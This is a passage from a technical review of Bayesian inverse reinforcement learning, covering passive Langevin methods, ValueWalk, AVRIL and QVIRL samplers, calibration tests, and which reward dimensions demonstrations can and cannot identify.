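Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021) give a different finite-time guarantee in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*. They also call their problem inverse reinforcement learning, but their data come from watching other agents learn. Each agent adjusts a parameter vector θ by noisy gradient steps to reduce a cost J(θ), or equivalently to raise a reward. The observer sees the successive values of θ and recovers each noisy gradient by dividing the change in θ by the step size. It then tries to reconstruct the whole function J from these gradients.

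Langevin dynamics is a way of sampling that combines a downhill step along the gradient of J with random noise. In the long run, and for small steps, it samples from a density proportional to exp(−βJ), where β sets how strongly the density favours low costs. The logarithm of the density of the samples then gives J up to scale and a constant. The ordinary algorithm needs the gradient at its own current point x, but this observer cannot choose where the agents compute theirs. Krishnamurthy and Yin's passive version therefore weights each gradient by a kernel, a function that is large when θ is close to x and small otherwise:

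xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − ε π₀(xₖ) [K(θₖ − xₖ) (β/2) gₖ − ∇π₀(xₖ)] + √ε π₀(xₖ) ξₖ

Here gₖ is the observed gradient at θₖ, ξₖ is standard Gaussian noise, ε is the step size, and π₀ is the density from which the agents draw their starting points. Useful gradients arrive more often where π₀ is large, so the algorithm also scales the noise by π₀ to keep the gradient and noise in balance. Krishnamurthy and Yin prove that the algorithm approaches the correct continuous process as ε shrinks to zero, but they do not bound the error for a fixed step size and number of steps.

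Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, supply such a bound. They measure error by the 2-Wasserstein distance. This pairs draws from the two distributions so that they lie as close together as possible, and takes the root-mean-square distance within the pairs. For an accuracy parameter δ, their theorem bounds this distance by a constant times δ√log(1/δ), provided that

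ε ≤ (δ / log(1/δ))² and kε = βc log(1/δ),

where k is the number of steps and c is a constant that describes how quickly the continuous process forgets its start. For δ = 0.01, k is at least 980,000 × βc. The available bound on c grows exponentially with the dimension of θ.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The observer knows π₀, and the agents' gradients are unbiased, with noise of bounded variance.
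- The agents never settle down. Their gradients stay above a threshold in size, which Snow and Krishnamurthy arrange by restarting an agent from π₀ whenever it gets close to a stationary point. As the threshold goes to zero, the error bound grows without limit.
- The kernel is narrow. For a Gaussian kernel, the required width shrinks exponentially with the dimension. A narrower kernel should lengthen the run, since fewer gradients fall near x, but Snow and Krishnamurthy say they have not fully quantified this cost.
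- J has a bounded slope. On an unbounded space, its slope must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the origin. These two conditions contradict each other, so the theorem as stated can hold only on a bounded region.

Even where the theorem holds, it does not cover Bayesian IRL from demonstrations. When the agents are learning policies, θ contains policy parameters and J(θ) is the expected cost of a policy, so the observer recovers the cost of each policy, not a reward for each state. The density exp(−βJ) encodes J and contains no prior over rewards or likelihood of demonstrated actions. It is a posterior only if the agents are doing Bayesian inference and their gradients are those of a log-posterior. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) develops this application. A learner that can compute the gradient of its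 own log-posterior, as it can with preferences, can use ordinary Langevin dynamics without the kernel.

### Finite-time guarantees for a single estimate

Other finite-time results do start from demonstrations but find one reward instead of a distribution. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2022) fits a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator by gradient ascent. When the reward is linear, the gradient is the expert's expected discounted feature total minus that of the policy induced by the current reward. Computing this gradient exactly would require solving the decision process at every step, so the algorithm alternates one policy improvement with one reward update, using one trajectory from the expert and one from the current policy.

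The convergence result assumes that every policy leads quickly to a stable long-run distribution over states, and that the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. After K updates with a step size proportional to 1/√K, the average squared length of the gradient is of order 1/√K, so making it ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many updates. If the reward is a neural network, a small gradient shows only that the algorithm is near a stationary point, which need not be the best fit. If the reward is linear in features, the objective is concave, so every stationary point is a global optimum.

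The objective is an average over the expert's whole distribution of trajectories, so the theorem covers how many updates are needed but not how many demonstrations. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) also defines a version of the objective for a finite data set. For the min-max estimate, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories, when the reward is linear and the data can identify every weight.

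Zeng and colleagues also multiply the log-probability of the action at step t by γᵗ. This makes the values telescope exactly under discounting, but later actions get less weight than in a true likelihood, so the optimum need not be the posterior mode under a uniform prior.

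## Sampling and approximating through action values

A mixing bound limits the number of steps a sampler needs, but not the planning that each step may require. Even PolicyWalk, which reuses its old policy where it can, has to plan again whenever the best policy changes.

Economists face the same computational burden when they infer preferences from a sequence of choices. In *Model-Adaptive Approach to Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Large State Spaces* (2025), 10,000 Markov chain steps for a model of shoppers who stock up on goods took between 1.6 and 3.3 days, even with a new, faster planning method. Imai, Jain and Ching (2009), in *Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, had already proposed planning and sampling at the same time. At each step, their sampler updates its value estimates with one round of the Bellman equation and reuses values from earlier steps. Their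 working paper includes a proof that the draws converge to the true posterior from any starting point, but the proof does not bound the number of steps needed. The method is still in use, for example in *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026).

### Proposing action values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues (2024) introduced, avoids planning by working backwards. Finding Q∗ from a reward is expensive, but finding the reward from Q∗ takes one application of the Bellman equation:

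R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) max Q(s′,b), summing over next states s′ and taking the largest value over actions b.

In the one-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose the sampler proposes action values of 10 for left and 9 for right. Subtracting the discounted best value, 0.9 × 10 = 9, from each gives rewards of 1 for left and 0 for right, which is the candidate R₁ from the beginning. Vectors of action values and reward functions correspond one to one, with each vector giving the optimal action values for its reward function.

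For each proposed vector Q, ValueWalk computes the reward, looks up that reward's prior density, and multiplies it by the likelihood, which it can read directly from Q. It also multiplies by a determinant, because the change of variables stretches some regions more than others. The prior density of Q is

p(Q) = p(R) × det(I − γP̄),

where P̄ gives the probability of moving from one state-action pair to another under the best policy for Q. This determinant equals that of the smaller matrix I − γTπ, which has one row per state. It depends only on the policy, so the program can store it until the best action changes somewhere.

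ValueWalk generates proposals with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats Q as the position of a particle, gives it a random momentum, and uses the gradient of the log-posterior to move it in a series of small steps. An accept-or-reject rule corrects the error from the finite steps. ValueWalk uses the No-U-Turn version, which extends the path until it begins to double back and then picks a point along it.

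Bajgar and colleagues prove that ValueWalk eventually samples the true reward posterior. They assume that the chain over action values can reach every region and satisfies detailed balance, which means that in the long run it moves from any region A to any region B as often as from B to A. The rewards computed along the way then satisfy detailed balance with respect to the reward posterior. The theorem does not bound the mixing time.

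The available results on the sampler itself do not fill this gap either. *A Theoretical Comparison of No-U-Turn Sampler Variants* (Gruffaz, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for a widely used variant when the gradient of the log-density changes at a bounded rate. Its bounds on mixing time apply to Gaussian targets, for which the number of steps grows only as the fourth root of the dimension. ValueWalk's target does not meet the smoothness condition for convergence. With an exact maximum, the gradient jumps wherever two actions tie, and the density itself can jump there too because the determinant changes with the policy.

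### Checking the determinant

The determinant is exact when the Bellman equation contains a true maximum, except at ties, which have probability zero. But Bajgar and colleagues replace the maximum with a softmax-weighted average, which is differentiable. Each action value gets a weight proportional to exp(ᾱQ), where ᾱ sets how closely the average follows the maximum. They keep the same determinant formula, with the softmax weights in P̄, which leaves out how the weights themselves change with Q.

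A state with two actions shows the size of the error. Staying pays a reward and returns to the same state, and leaving pays a reward and ends the episode. If w is the softmax weight on staying, the formula gives a determinant of 1 − γw. The correct value is

1 − γw[1 + ᾱ(1−w)(Q(stay) − Q(leave))].

With γ = 0.9, the formula and the correct value differ most when staying is better by about 2.4/ᾱ. The formula gives 0.17 there instead of 0.01, so the sampler gives such rewards about 17 times the prior weight they should have. Raising ᾱ confines the error to a narrower band around the tie but does not reduce its maximum.

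For γ above about 0.91, the correct determinant becomes negative in part of this band. There, the reward falls as Q(stay) rises, so some rewards correspond to three action values for staying. The change of variables is no longer one-to-one, and the proof of detailed balance fails. With four equally good ways of leaving, this happens for γ above about 0.80. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same behaviour in a small process with γ = 0.98, where the softmax average gave two solutions for the same rewards.

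One repair is to replace the average with the log-sum-exp function, (1/ᾱ) log Σ exp(ᾱQ). Its derivatives are exactly the softmax weights, so the formula for the determinant becomes correct. Asadi and Littman prove that a version differing only by a constant always has a unique solution. However, log-sum-exp exceeds the true maximum by up to (log k)/ᾱ when k actions tie. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) finds that the softmax average approaches the maximum faster than Asadi and Littman's version does. When ᾱ = α, the repaired sampler is exact for the maximum-entropy demonstrator.

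Leaving out the determinant can change the samples significantly, although Bajgar and colleagues report that it did not in their case. The determinant of I − γTπ lies between (1−γ)ᴺ, for a policy that stays put in every state, and 1, for a policy that never returns to a state. Omitting it multiplies the prior by the determinant's reciprocal, which favours rewards whose optimal policies stay put or go round in short loops. With nine states and γ = 0.9, this can change the relative weight of two rewards by a factor of up to a billion.

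In the example of staying or leaving, suppose both rewards have the same normal prior with mean zero. Staying then has a 50% prior probability of being optimal. Without the determinant, rewards that favour staying count ten times as much, and the probability rises to 91%. A few demonstrations of the expert leaving would largely remove this bias, because the remaining plausible rewards nearly all have the same determinant, which cancels. This probably explains the result with 50 demonstration steps on nine cells. Omitting the determinant should matter more in an environment where the expert leaves many states unvisited.

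### Log-concavity in the new coordinates

The demonstrator's likelihood is much easier to work with as a function of Q than as a function of the reward, because its logarithm is concave in Q. The log-likelihood is α times the sum of the demonstrated action values, which is linear in Q, minus the logarithms of the normalising sums, which are convex in Q. It is also concave for incomplete trajectories and random transitions, which caused difficulties when the likelihood was treated as a function of the reward.

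The prior then stops being log-concave. Suppose an expert can move to a junction and collect one of two final payoffs, without discounting, and all three rewards have standard normal priors. Let q₀ be the value of moving and q₁ and q₂ the values of the payoffs. The reward for moving is q₀ − max(q₁, q₂), so the log-prior is, up to a constant,

−½[(q₀ − max(q₁, q₂))² + q₁² + q₂²].

With q₀ = 4, this equals −4 at (q₁, q₂) = (2, 0) and at (0, 2), but −5.5 at their midpoint (1, 1), so the density at the midpoint is 22% of its value at either end. The determinant is 1 throughout because the expert never returns to an earlier state.

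Changing coordinates from rewards to action values does not alter the probability of any set of rewards. If a region of improbable rewards separates two explanations, a sampler that moves through action values in small steps must still cross it. Its steps may be more efficient, since changing one action value changes several rewards together. But the corridor posteriors remain difficult to sample because they have separate peaks, and a concave likelihood is not enough for the theorems on log-concave sampling to apply to ValueWalk.

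### Speed in gridworlds

ValueWalk's results matched PolicyWalk's on the nine-cell grid. The reward depended only on the state, so the chain moved through nine state values instead of action values. The prior on the reward was normal with a standard deviation of 10. After 100 warm-up steps, Bajgar and colleagues collected 1,000 samples, compared with a million for PolicyWalk, and R-hat was at most 1.01 for every reward.

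They also built a version of PolicyWalk that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which separates the benefit of better proposals from the benefit of avoiding planning. The entries are seconds per effective sample:

| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

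At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The Hamiltonian proposals account for a factor of about 13, and the switch from rewards to values accounts for the remaining factor of 24. ValueWalk's running time barely rises between 36 and 144 states, although the amount of matrix computation grows faster than the number of states. Fixed overheads probably take up most of the time at these sizes, so the flat trend is unlikely to continue for larger problems.

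Bajgar and colleagues report convergence evidence only for the smallest grid. They used the 36-state and 144-state grids to measure speed but report no R-hat or comparison of samples for either, so a stuck chain could have made the times look too short.

For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the weights of a small neural network that computes Q. It evaluates the reward prior at a chosen set of states and actions, using samples to estimate the average over next states. The algorithm does not include a determinant in this case, and there is no one-to-one change of variables when the number of weights differs from the number of rewards to evaluate. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the prior on the reward is not exactly the stated one.

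The continuous version still performed well at balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a simulated spacecraft. It came close to expert performance with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the approximate method of Chan and van der Schaar, but it took 2 to 19 hours, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes.

### Parallel Gibbs sampling

Another way to save time is to divide the planning among several processors. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) does this for demonstrations from an unknown number of experts with different rewards. Its sampler alternates between assigning trajectories to groups and updating each group's reward weights with a Metropolis step. Every likelihood evaluation involves planning with 100 rounds of the Bellman equation.

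Katupilla and Lakshminath give little evidence that their sampler converges. For two types of expert and 20 trajectories, they plot the number of groups over one run of 500 sweeps. The number settles at two after about 250 sweeps, well after the 100 they discard as warm-up. In a run of 300 sweeps with the same settings, the sampler found three groups, and agreement with the true grouping was 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). After 500 sweeps, agreement was 1. They conclude that the chain needs the extra time to escape an intermediate mode. They report neither R-hat nor effective sample size.

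Dividing the work among eight workers made the program 4.8 times as fast as with one, but agreement with the true grouping after 100 sweeps fell from 0.80 to 0.14, and with 16 workers it was 0.035. Each worker updates the weights using its own share of the trajectories, and the program then merges groups only if their weights agree to within a millionth. Two workers' copies of the same group usually differ by more than that, so the program counts them as separate groups.

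Katupilla and Lakshminath describe this as an engineering problem in the merging step and propose having a single process update the weights. Their fix would also address a theoretical problem. A worker that updates a group's weights from part of the data is not sampling from the posterior given all the data, so the usual convergence theorem does not apply to the parallel version.

### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

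Variational inference replaces the random walk with an optimisation. The user chooses a family of manageable distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q closest to the posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p), the average of log(q/p) under q. Minimising it is equivalent to maximising

average log-likelihood under q − KL(q‖prior),

which does not contain the posterior's unknown normalising constant.

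A Markov chain that satisfies the convergence theorem gets closer to the posterior the longer it runs. Running a variational method longer cannot bring it closer than the best approximation in its family, and the optimiser may not find that approximation. For example, if a posterior has two separate peaks, a single Gaussian that minimises KL(q‖p) will usually fit only one of them, because the divergence heavily penalises probability placed in the gap.

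Even for a posterior with one peak, the fitted distribution can be too narrow. Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024) prove in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* that if the unknowns are correlated in the posterior, an approximation that treats them all as independent can match at most one of three measures of uncertainty: the variance of each unknown, the precision of each (the corresponding diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix), or the determinant of the covariance matrix. For Gaussians, minimising KL(q‖p) matches the precisions and understates the variances.

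If two rewards have a correlation of 0.8, the fitted standard deviations are 60% of the true ones. An interval meant to contain the true reward with 90% probability then contains it with 68% probability. Such correlations are common in IRL. In the nine-cell grid, Bajgar and colleagues found that some rewards were very tightly correlated and the posterior had sharp edges and skewed tails, which a Gaussian cannot reproduce.

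### AVRIL

Chan and van der Schaar's Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL) brought variational inference to Bayesian IRL. A neural network takes a state, or a state and an action, and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian over its reward. Optimizing the natural objective would require computing the optimal action values for every reward drawn from these Gaussians and differentiating through the planning algorithm. AVRIL instead trains a second network, Qθ, to estimate one set of action values for the whole distribution.

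A soft constraint ties the two networks together. For each recorded transition from (s,a) to (s′,a′), the objective adds

log P(a | s, Qθ) − KL(q(R(s,a))‖prior) + λ log q(Qθ(s,a) − γQθ(s′,a′)).

The first term is higher when Qθ predicts the expert's action. The second keeps the reward distribution near the prior. The third, weighted by λ, encourages the reward implied by Qθ to be likely under q. Training adjusts both networks at once, without planning or a model of the environment.

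Chan and van der Schaar call the joint fit "theoretically suspect" because action values belong to a single reward and cannot represent a distribution over rewards. They leave it to future work to bound how far the approximation is from the posterior.

A short calculation, not in the AVRIL paper, shows how λ affects the variance of q. Suppose the implied reward at a transition equals the prior mean. If λ is below 1, the objective is highest when the variance of q is 1 − λ times the prior variance. If λ is 1 or more, the variance shrinks to zero. An implied reward far from the prior mean gives a larger variance, but it still depends only on λ and that reward. The number of demonstrations has no effect, because each transition adds one KL term and one penalty. The user's choice of λ therefore largely determines the spread that AVRIL reports at visited states, whereas a posterior should narrow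 as evidence accumulates.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) saw this sensitivity in a nine-state grid. At λ = 0.1, AVRIL essentially returned the prior. At λ = 0.2, its posterior standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states, where sampling gave values between 40 and 64. At λ = 0.5, it was below 0.001 in eight states. The standard deviation collapsed well before λ reached 1, possibly because they adapted AVRIL to known dynamics and applied a penalty for each of a state's five actions. If the KL term counts the state's reward only once, the factor becomes 1 − 5λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.2.

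### QVIRL

Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues presented at a conference in August 2026, fits a distribution over action values instead of a single estimate. It reuses ValueWalk's idea of computing rewards from action values. One evaluation of its objective works as follows:

1. A neural network takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and standard deviation of Q∗, together with a short vector called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings sets the correlation between their action values. This gives a joint Gaussian over any set of action values.
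2. The Bellman equation needs the maximum over the next actions, and the maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian. QVIRL uses a method from 1961 by Charles Clark, which takes the maximum of two at a time and replaces each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The reward is then a linear combination of Gaussians, with a mean and variance that the program can calculate.
3. The probability of a demonstrated action is the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain action values. A formula approximates this average by shrinking the differences between mean action values according to their uncertainty.
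4. The objective to minimise is the negative sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, plus the divergence of the reward distribution from the prior. Gradient steps adjust the network.

QVIRL models the correlations that an independent approximation would lose, but it has no bound on its distance from the posterior either. Besides using the three Gaussian approximations, it has a slightly different objective from standard variational inference, which averages the log-likelihood under q. QVIRL instead takes the logarithm of each action's average probability under q, so minimizing its objective would not give the posterior even if q could be any distribution.

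In the one-state example, the posterior probability of R₁ after two moves to the left is 79%, but exactly minimising an objective of QVIRL's type would give 75%. After ten such moves, the posterior odds would be about 740 to 1, but minimising the objective would give about 130 to 1. This error overstates uncertainty, so it can partly offset the usual tendency of variational methods to understate it.

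### Results on 100 gridworlds

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. Each state had a reward drawn from a Gaussian, and each intended move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The learner saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each from a Boltzmann-rational expert with α = 2. They used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as the true posterior. They chose AVRIL's λ on ten other gridworlds to minimise the distance between AVRIL's posterior and ValueWalk's, which gave AVRIL an advantage.

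| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance from ValueWalk's reward posterior | 0 | 0.486 | 1.704 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted policy | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return of the apprentice's policy | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The reward distance is the average distance that samples of one distribution must move to match the other. The policy distance is total variation. Returns are scaled so that a random policy is at 0 and the optimal policy is at 100, and all of them are for policies optimal for the posterior mean reward.

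QVIRL clearly approximates the reward posterior better than AVRIL. AVRIL's intervals are much too narrow, and its apprentice does worse than acting at random. QVIRL's advantage in predicting the expert's actions is much smaller, with a policy distance of 0.207 against AVRIL's 0.250, so a method can predict behaviour about as well as another while giving a far worse account of the reward.

QVIRL is weaker in the tail of the posterior, which matters most for safety. Bajgar and colleagues also trained policies to maximise the average return in the worst tenth of cases under the posterior. Measured with ValueWalk's samples, the ValueWalk policy scored 62.1 on this criterion and the QVIRL policy scored 49.7. QVIRL's ordinary policy scored 49.0, so planning for the worst cases improved its score by only 0.7.

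QVIRL can also handle much harder problems than ValueWalk can. Trained from screen images and 20 demonstrations per game, its policy scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong method that learns a single estimate, scored 20.0 and 740. These scores measure only how well the policies play. No sampler can supply a reference posterior for these games, so QVIRL's uncertainty about the reward can't be checked against one.

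### Limits of calibration tests

A method can reach 90% coverage without learning anything from the demonstrations. The guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) points out that the prior itself passes such tests, because its 90% intervals contain 90% of the rewards drawn from it. In the gridworld test, the expert visited at most 25 of the 64 states. Many of the unvisited states' rewards must have had posteriors close to the prior, and their intervals would pass almost automatically. The distance from ValueWalk's samples is more informative, but it is only as reliable as those samples.

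Coverage is also an average over rewards and over problems. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, and checking intervals for one reward at a time does not test whether the method gets the correlations between rewards right. A test on 100 simulated problems is unlikely to include the hard ones. In the corridor example with d = 25, an expert enters the junction in about one in 1.7 million problems drawn from the prior, so a sampler that got stuck on every such problem would still have excellent average coverage.

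A small difference from 90% could come from the learner's prior rather than a failure of the sampler. Bajgar and colleagues made the 10% of states with the highest rewards terminal, along with some states chosen at random. Knowing which states are terminal therefore gives information about their rewards, but the prior treats every state alike. Even an exact posterior under that prior could miss 90% slightly, which may explain ValueWalk's 88.8%.

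Apart from this detail, the simulation matched the learner's assumptions. The rewards came from the learner's prior, and the expert chose actions by the Boltzmann rule with the same α. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) states that calibration checks of this kind assume the fitted model also generated the data. *Coverage is not enough* (2026) describes good coverage under these conditions as a sign of self-consistency. The gridworld results are thus evidence that ValueWalk and QVIRL compute the posterior accurately when the model is correct. If a human demonstrator chose actions in some other way, both methods could compute the posterior perfectly and still produce intervals that exclude the true reward.

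## What unlimited demonstrations determine

Even with the right demonstrator model, an exact posterior and unlimited demonstrations, a learner usually cannot recover the true reward. The learner can infer from a Boltzmann-rational expert's choices how the actions in each state compare, but many rewards produce the same comparisons. The posterior concentrates on those rewards, and their probabilities relative to each other stay the same as in the prior.

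### Posterior consistency

A posterior is consistent at a true reward R₀ if the posterior probability of every neighbourhood of R₀ tends to 1 as demonstrations from R₀ accumulate. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if unlimited data would determine the unknown, the posterior is consistent at every true value outside some set that has prior probability zero. This is the oldest general consistency theorem, and it needs almost no other conditions, but its guarantee depends on the prior. For example, if the prior excludes rewards above Rmax = 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee consistency for an expert with a reward of 2.

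Lorraine Schwartz gave conditions in 1965 that apply to one particular true value:

- The prior gives positive probability to the rewards whose predictions lie within ε of the truth's in Kullback–Leibler divergence, for every ε above zero.
- For every neighbourhood of the truth, some statistical test can tell the truth from everything outside the neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink to zero as data grow.

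Both conditions are easy to check for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with finitely many states and actions. If a reward differs from R₀ by at most Δ in every entry, the log-probability of any choice differs by at most 2αΔ/(1−γ). Any prior density that is positive around R₀ therefore meets the first condition. The learner can meet the second by using the frequency of each action in each state, provided that the demonstrator visits every state infinitely often. But the learner cannot use these frequencies to distinguish rewards that lead to the same choices. Schwartz's theorem applies only after the learner groups such rewards together, and the posterior then concentrates on the group that contains R₀.

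### The flat set of rewards

The Boltzmann rule gives

log P(a | s) − log P(b | s) = α [Q∗(s,a) − Q∗(s,b)],

so a learner who knows α can read the differences between action values directly from the choice frequencies. These differences determine the advantage A∗(s,a) = Q∗(s,a) − V∗(s), which is zero for the best action in a state and negative for the others. They say nothing about V∗ itself.

Now take any function V of the state and define

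R(s,a) = A∗(s,a) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

This reward predicts exactly the observed frequencies because its optimal action values are Q(s,a) = A∗(s,a) + V(s). The largest advantage in each state is zero, so the largest Q in state s is V(s). Adding the discounted average of V to R(s,a) therefore gives Q(s,a), as the Bellman equation requires. That equation has only one solution, so Q gives the optimal action values for R. Conversely, every reward that predicts the same choices has this form, with its own optimal values as V.

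*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves the corresponding result for a maximum-entropy demonstrator, with (1/α) log P(a | s) in place of A∗. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) covers both demonstrators and also lets the reward depend on the next state. It calls the V terms potential shaping, a name from earlier work on reward changes that preserve optimal policies. *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (Ortega, 2026) finds a similar ambiguity in choice rules that are exact Bayesian updates of a baseline distribution. Behaviour then determines the relative incentives within a context, but not their overall level.

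The reward functions of this form are a flat set, like a line or a plane, with one dimension for each state. With 64 states and four actions, a reward function has 256 values. The choices fix three differences between actions in each state, or 192 numbers, and leave the other 64 dimensions undetermined however many demonstrations there are. If the reward could also depend on the next state, it would have 16,384 values, and the choices would still fix only 192 numbers.

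The likelihood is the same everywhere on the flat set, so demonstrations never change the relative weight of two rewards in it. The limiting posterior is therefore the prior density on the flat set, rescaled to integrate to 1. Changing variables from rewards to A∗ and V introduces a determinant, the same one as in ValueWalk, but it depends only on the best policy. All rewards in the set share that policy, so the determinant cancels.

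In the one-state example, suppose that R₁ is true and that the rewards for left and right have independent standard normal priors. Unlimited data fix the difference between the two rewards at 1. The limiting posterior has means of 0.5 and −0.5, and each reward has a standard deviation of 0.71, down from 1. With 64 states and four actions, there are 256 rewards. Under the same independent priors, they keep a quarter of their prior variance on average, so a typical standard deviation only halves.

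### Where the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity does not reduce the performance of an apprentice in the same environment. A policy's shortfall from the optimum is the expected discounted sum of −A∗ along its path, and this sum is the same for every reward in the flat set. The posterior mean also lies in the set, so its optimal policy is optimal for the true reward. Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean's policy can contradict the demonstrations, but this objection no longer applies in the limit.

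Even unlimited demonstrations in one environment may not determine which actions are best in another. Suppose an expert can take a left door to room x or a right door to room y, and stays in whichever room it enters. Under one reward function, each step in room x gives a reward of 1 and nothing else gives any. Under another, only walking through the left door gives a reward, which is 9. With γ = 0.9, the left door is better by 9 in both cases, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two reward functions. If the rooms are swapped, the right door is better by 9 under the first reward function, but the left door is still better by 9 under the second.

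Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on the next state. Some state-action pairs have different transition probabilities in the old and new environments. For any choice of expected rewards at these pairs in the new environment, some reward function produces them and still fits the old demonstrations perfectly. Demonstrations alone therefore guarantee nothing about the new environment where it differs from the old one.

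### Rewards that depend only on the state

A learner can rule out a reward for using a door by assuming that the reward depends on the state alone. The formula for R(s,a) must then give the same value for every action in a state, which constrains V given the known advantages. Two candidates for V can both satisfy this constraint only if, in every state, the expected value of their difference at the next state is the same for all actions. If only constant functions have this property, the data determine the reward up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient for maximum-entropy demonstrators, and the same linear equations hold for Boltzmann-rational ones.

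When moves are deterministic, Cao and colleagues turn this into a test on a graph. They link two states whenever some state has one action leading to the first and another leading to the second. The data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states. A walker on a chessboard who must move to an adjacent square at every step fails the test, because every link joins two squares of the same colour. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 0.9 from that of every white square would not change any choice. If the walker can stay put by bumping into a wall, some links join the two colours and only a single constant remains ambiguous, so the learner recovers 63 of the reward's 64 dimensions.

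Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features can have a similar effect. One expert is then enough to determine the weights, as long as no combination of the features is a shaping term of the form V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Constant rewards have this form, so if the features can produce a constant, the demonstrations cannot determine what constant has been added to the reward.

### An unknown rationality coefficient

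If the learner does not know α, the frequencies determine only the product αA∗, and the number of unlearned reward dimensions rises from 64 to 65. Only the prior can then distinguish a careful expert with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf meant to separate the reward from α by requiring the rewards to be positive and sum to 1. This doesn't fully separate them, because after the rewards are rescaled, adding a constant to each can make them sum to 1 again. In a one-state problem, rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 with α = 1 predict the same choices as 0.7 and 0.3 with α = 2, and both pairs meet the requirement. Setting the smallest reward to 0 and the largest to 1 would remove the ambiguity in this example.

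### States the learner never sees

Skalse and colleagues also analyze complete trajectories from a fixed set of starting states. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with nonzero probability, so over unlimited trajectories it visits every state it can reach. The trajectories don't constrain the rewards of unreachable states. If 16 of the 64 states are unreachable, their 64 rewards (four per state) remain undetermined, along with one dimension for each of the other 48 states, for a total of 112 undetermined dimensions.

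A different problem arises when the expert reaches states that the observer does not see. The values of earlier states depend on the best action in the hidden state, so the rewards that fit the demonstrations need not form a flat set. In the corridor example, suppose the observer watches a Boltzmann-rational expert choose between the payoff of 25 and the junction an unlimited number of times, but never sees which corridor it enters. If the expert enters the junction half the time, the better corridor must be worth exactly 25. The pairs of corridor totals that fit form an L, with one corridor worth 25 and the other worth anything up to 25.

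Under the Gaussian prior, the density at the corner of the L, where both corridors are worth 25, is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ times the peak density on each arm. The only path between the arms passes through this corner. Unlimited demonstrations make the bottleneck worse because they rule out rewards for which neither corridor is worth entering, which would otherwise provide a shortcut between the arms.

### Experts in several environments

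Observing a second expert with the same reward can reveal more about that reward, even after unlimited demonstrations from the first, if the second expert has different transitions or a different discount factor. In the example with two doors, watching the second expert choose after the rooms have been swapped shows whether the experts want room x or like the left door.

Cao and colleagues prove that two such maximum-entropy experts determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that a program can check. Each expert has its own unknown value function, and the two must imply the same reward:

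A₁(s,a) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = A₂(s,a) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The subscripts mark the two experts, and E₁ and E₂ average over next states in their respective environments. In this form, the condition also covers Boltzmann-rational experts, with A∗ in place of each expert's A. With N states and k actions, there are Nk linear equations in 2N unknown values. One degree of freedom always remains, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change either expert's choices. The experts therefore determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2N − 1, which is 127 for 64 states.

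The two-door problem has three states, so it needs a rank of 5, but its rank is 4. The two experts determine the difference in reward between the rooms and the difference between the doors, but not the general level of reward at the doors relative to the rooms, because nobody ever returns to the doors. That ambiguity could matter in a building where people do return.

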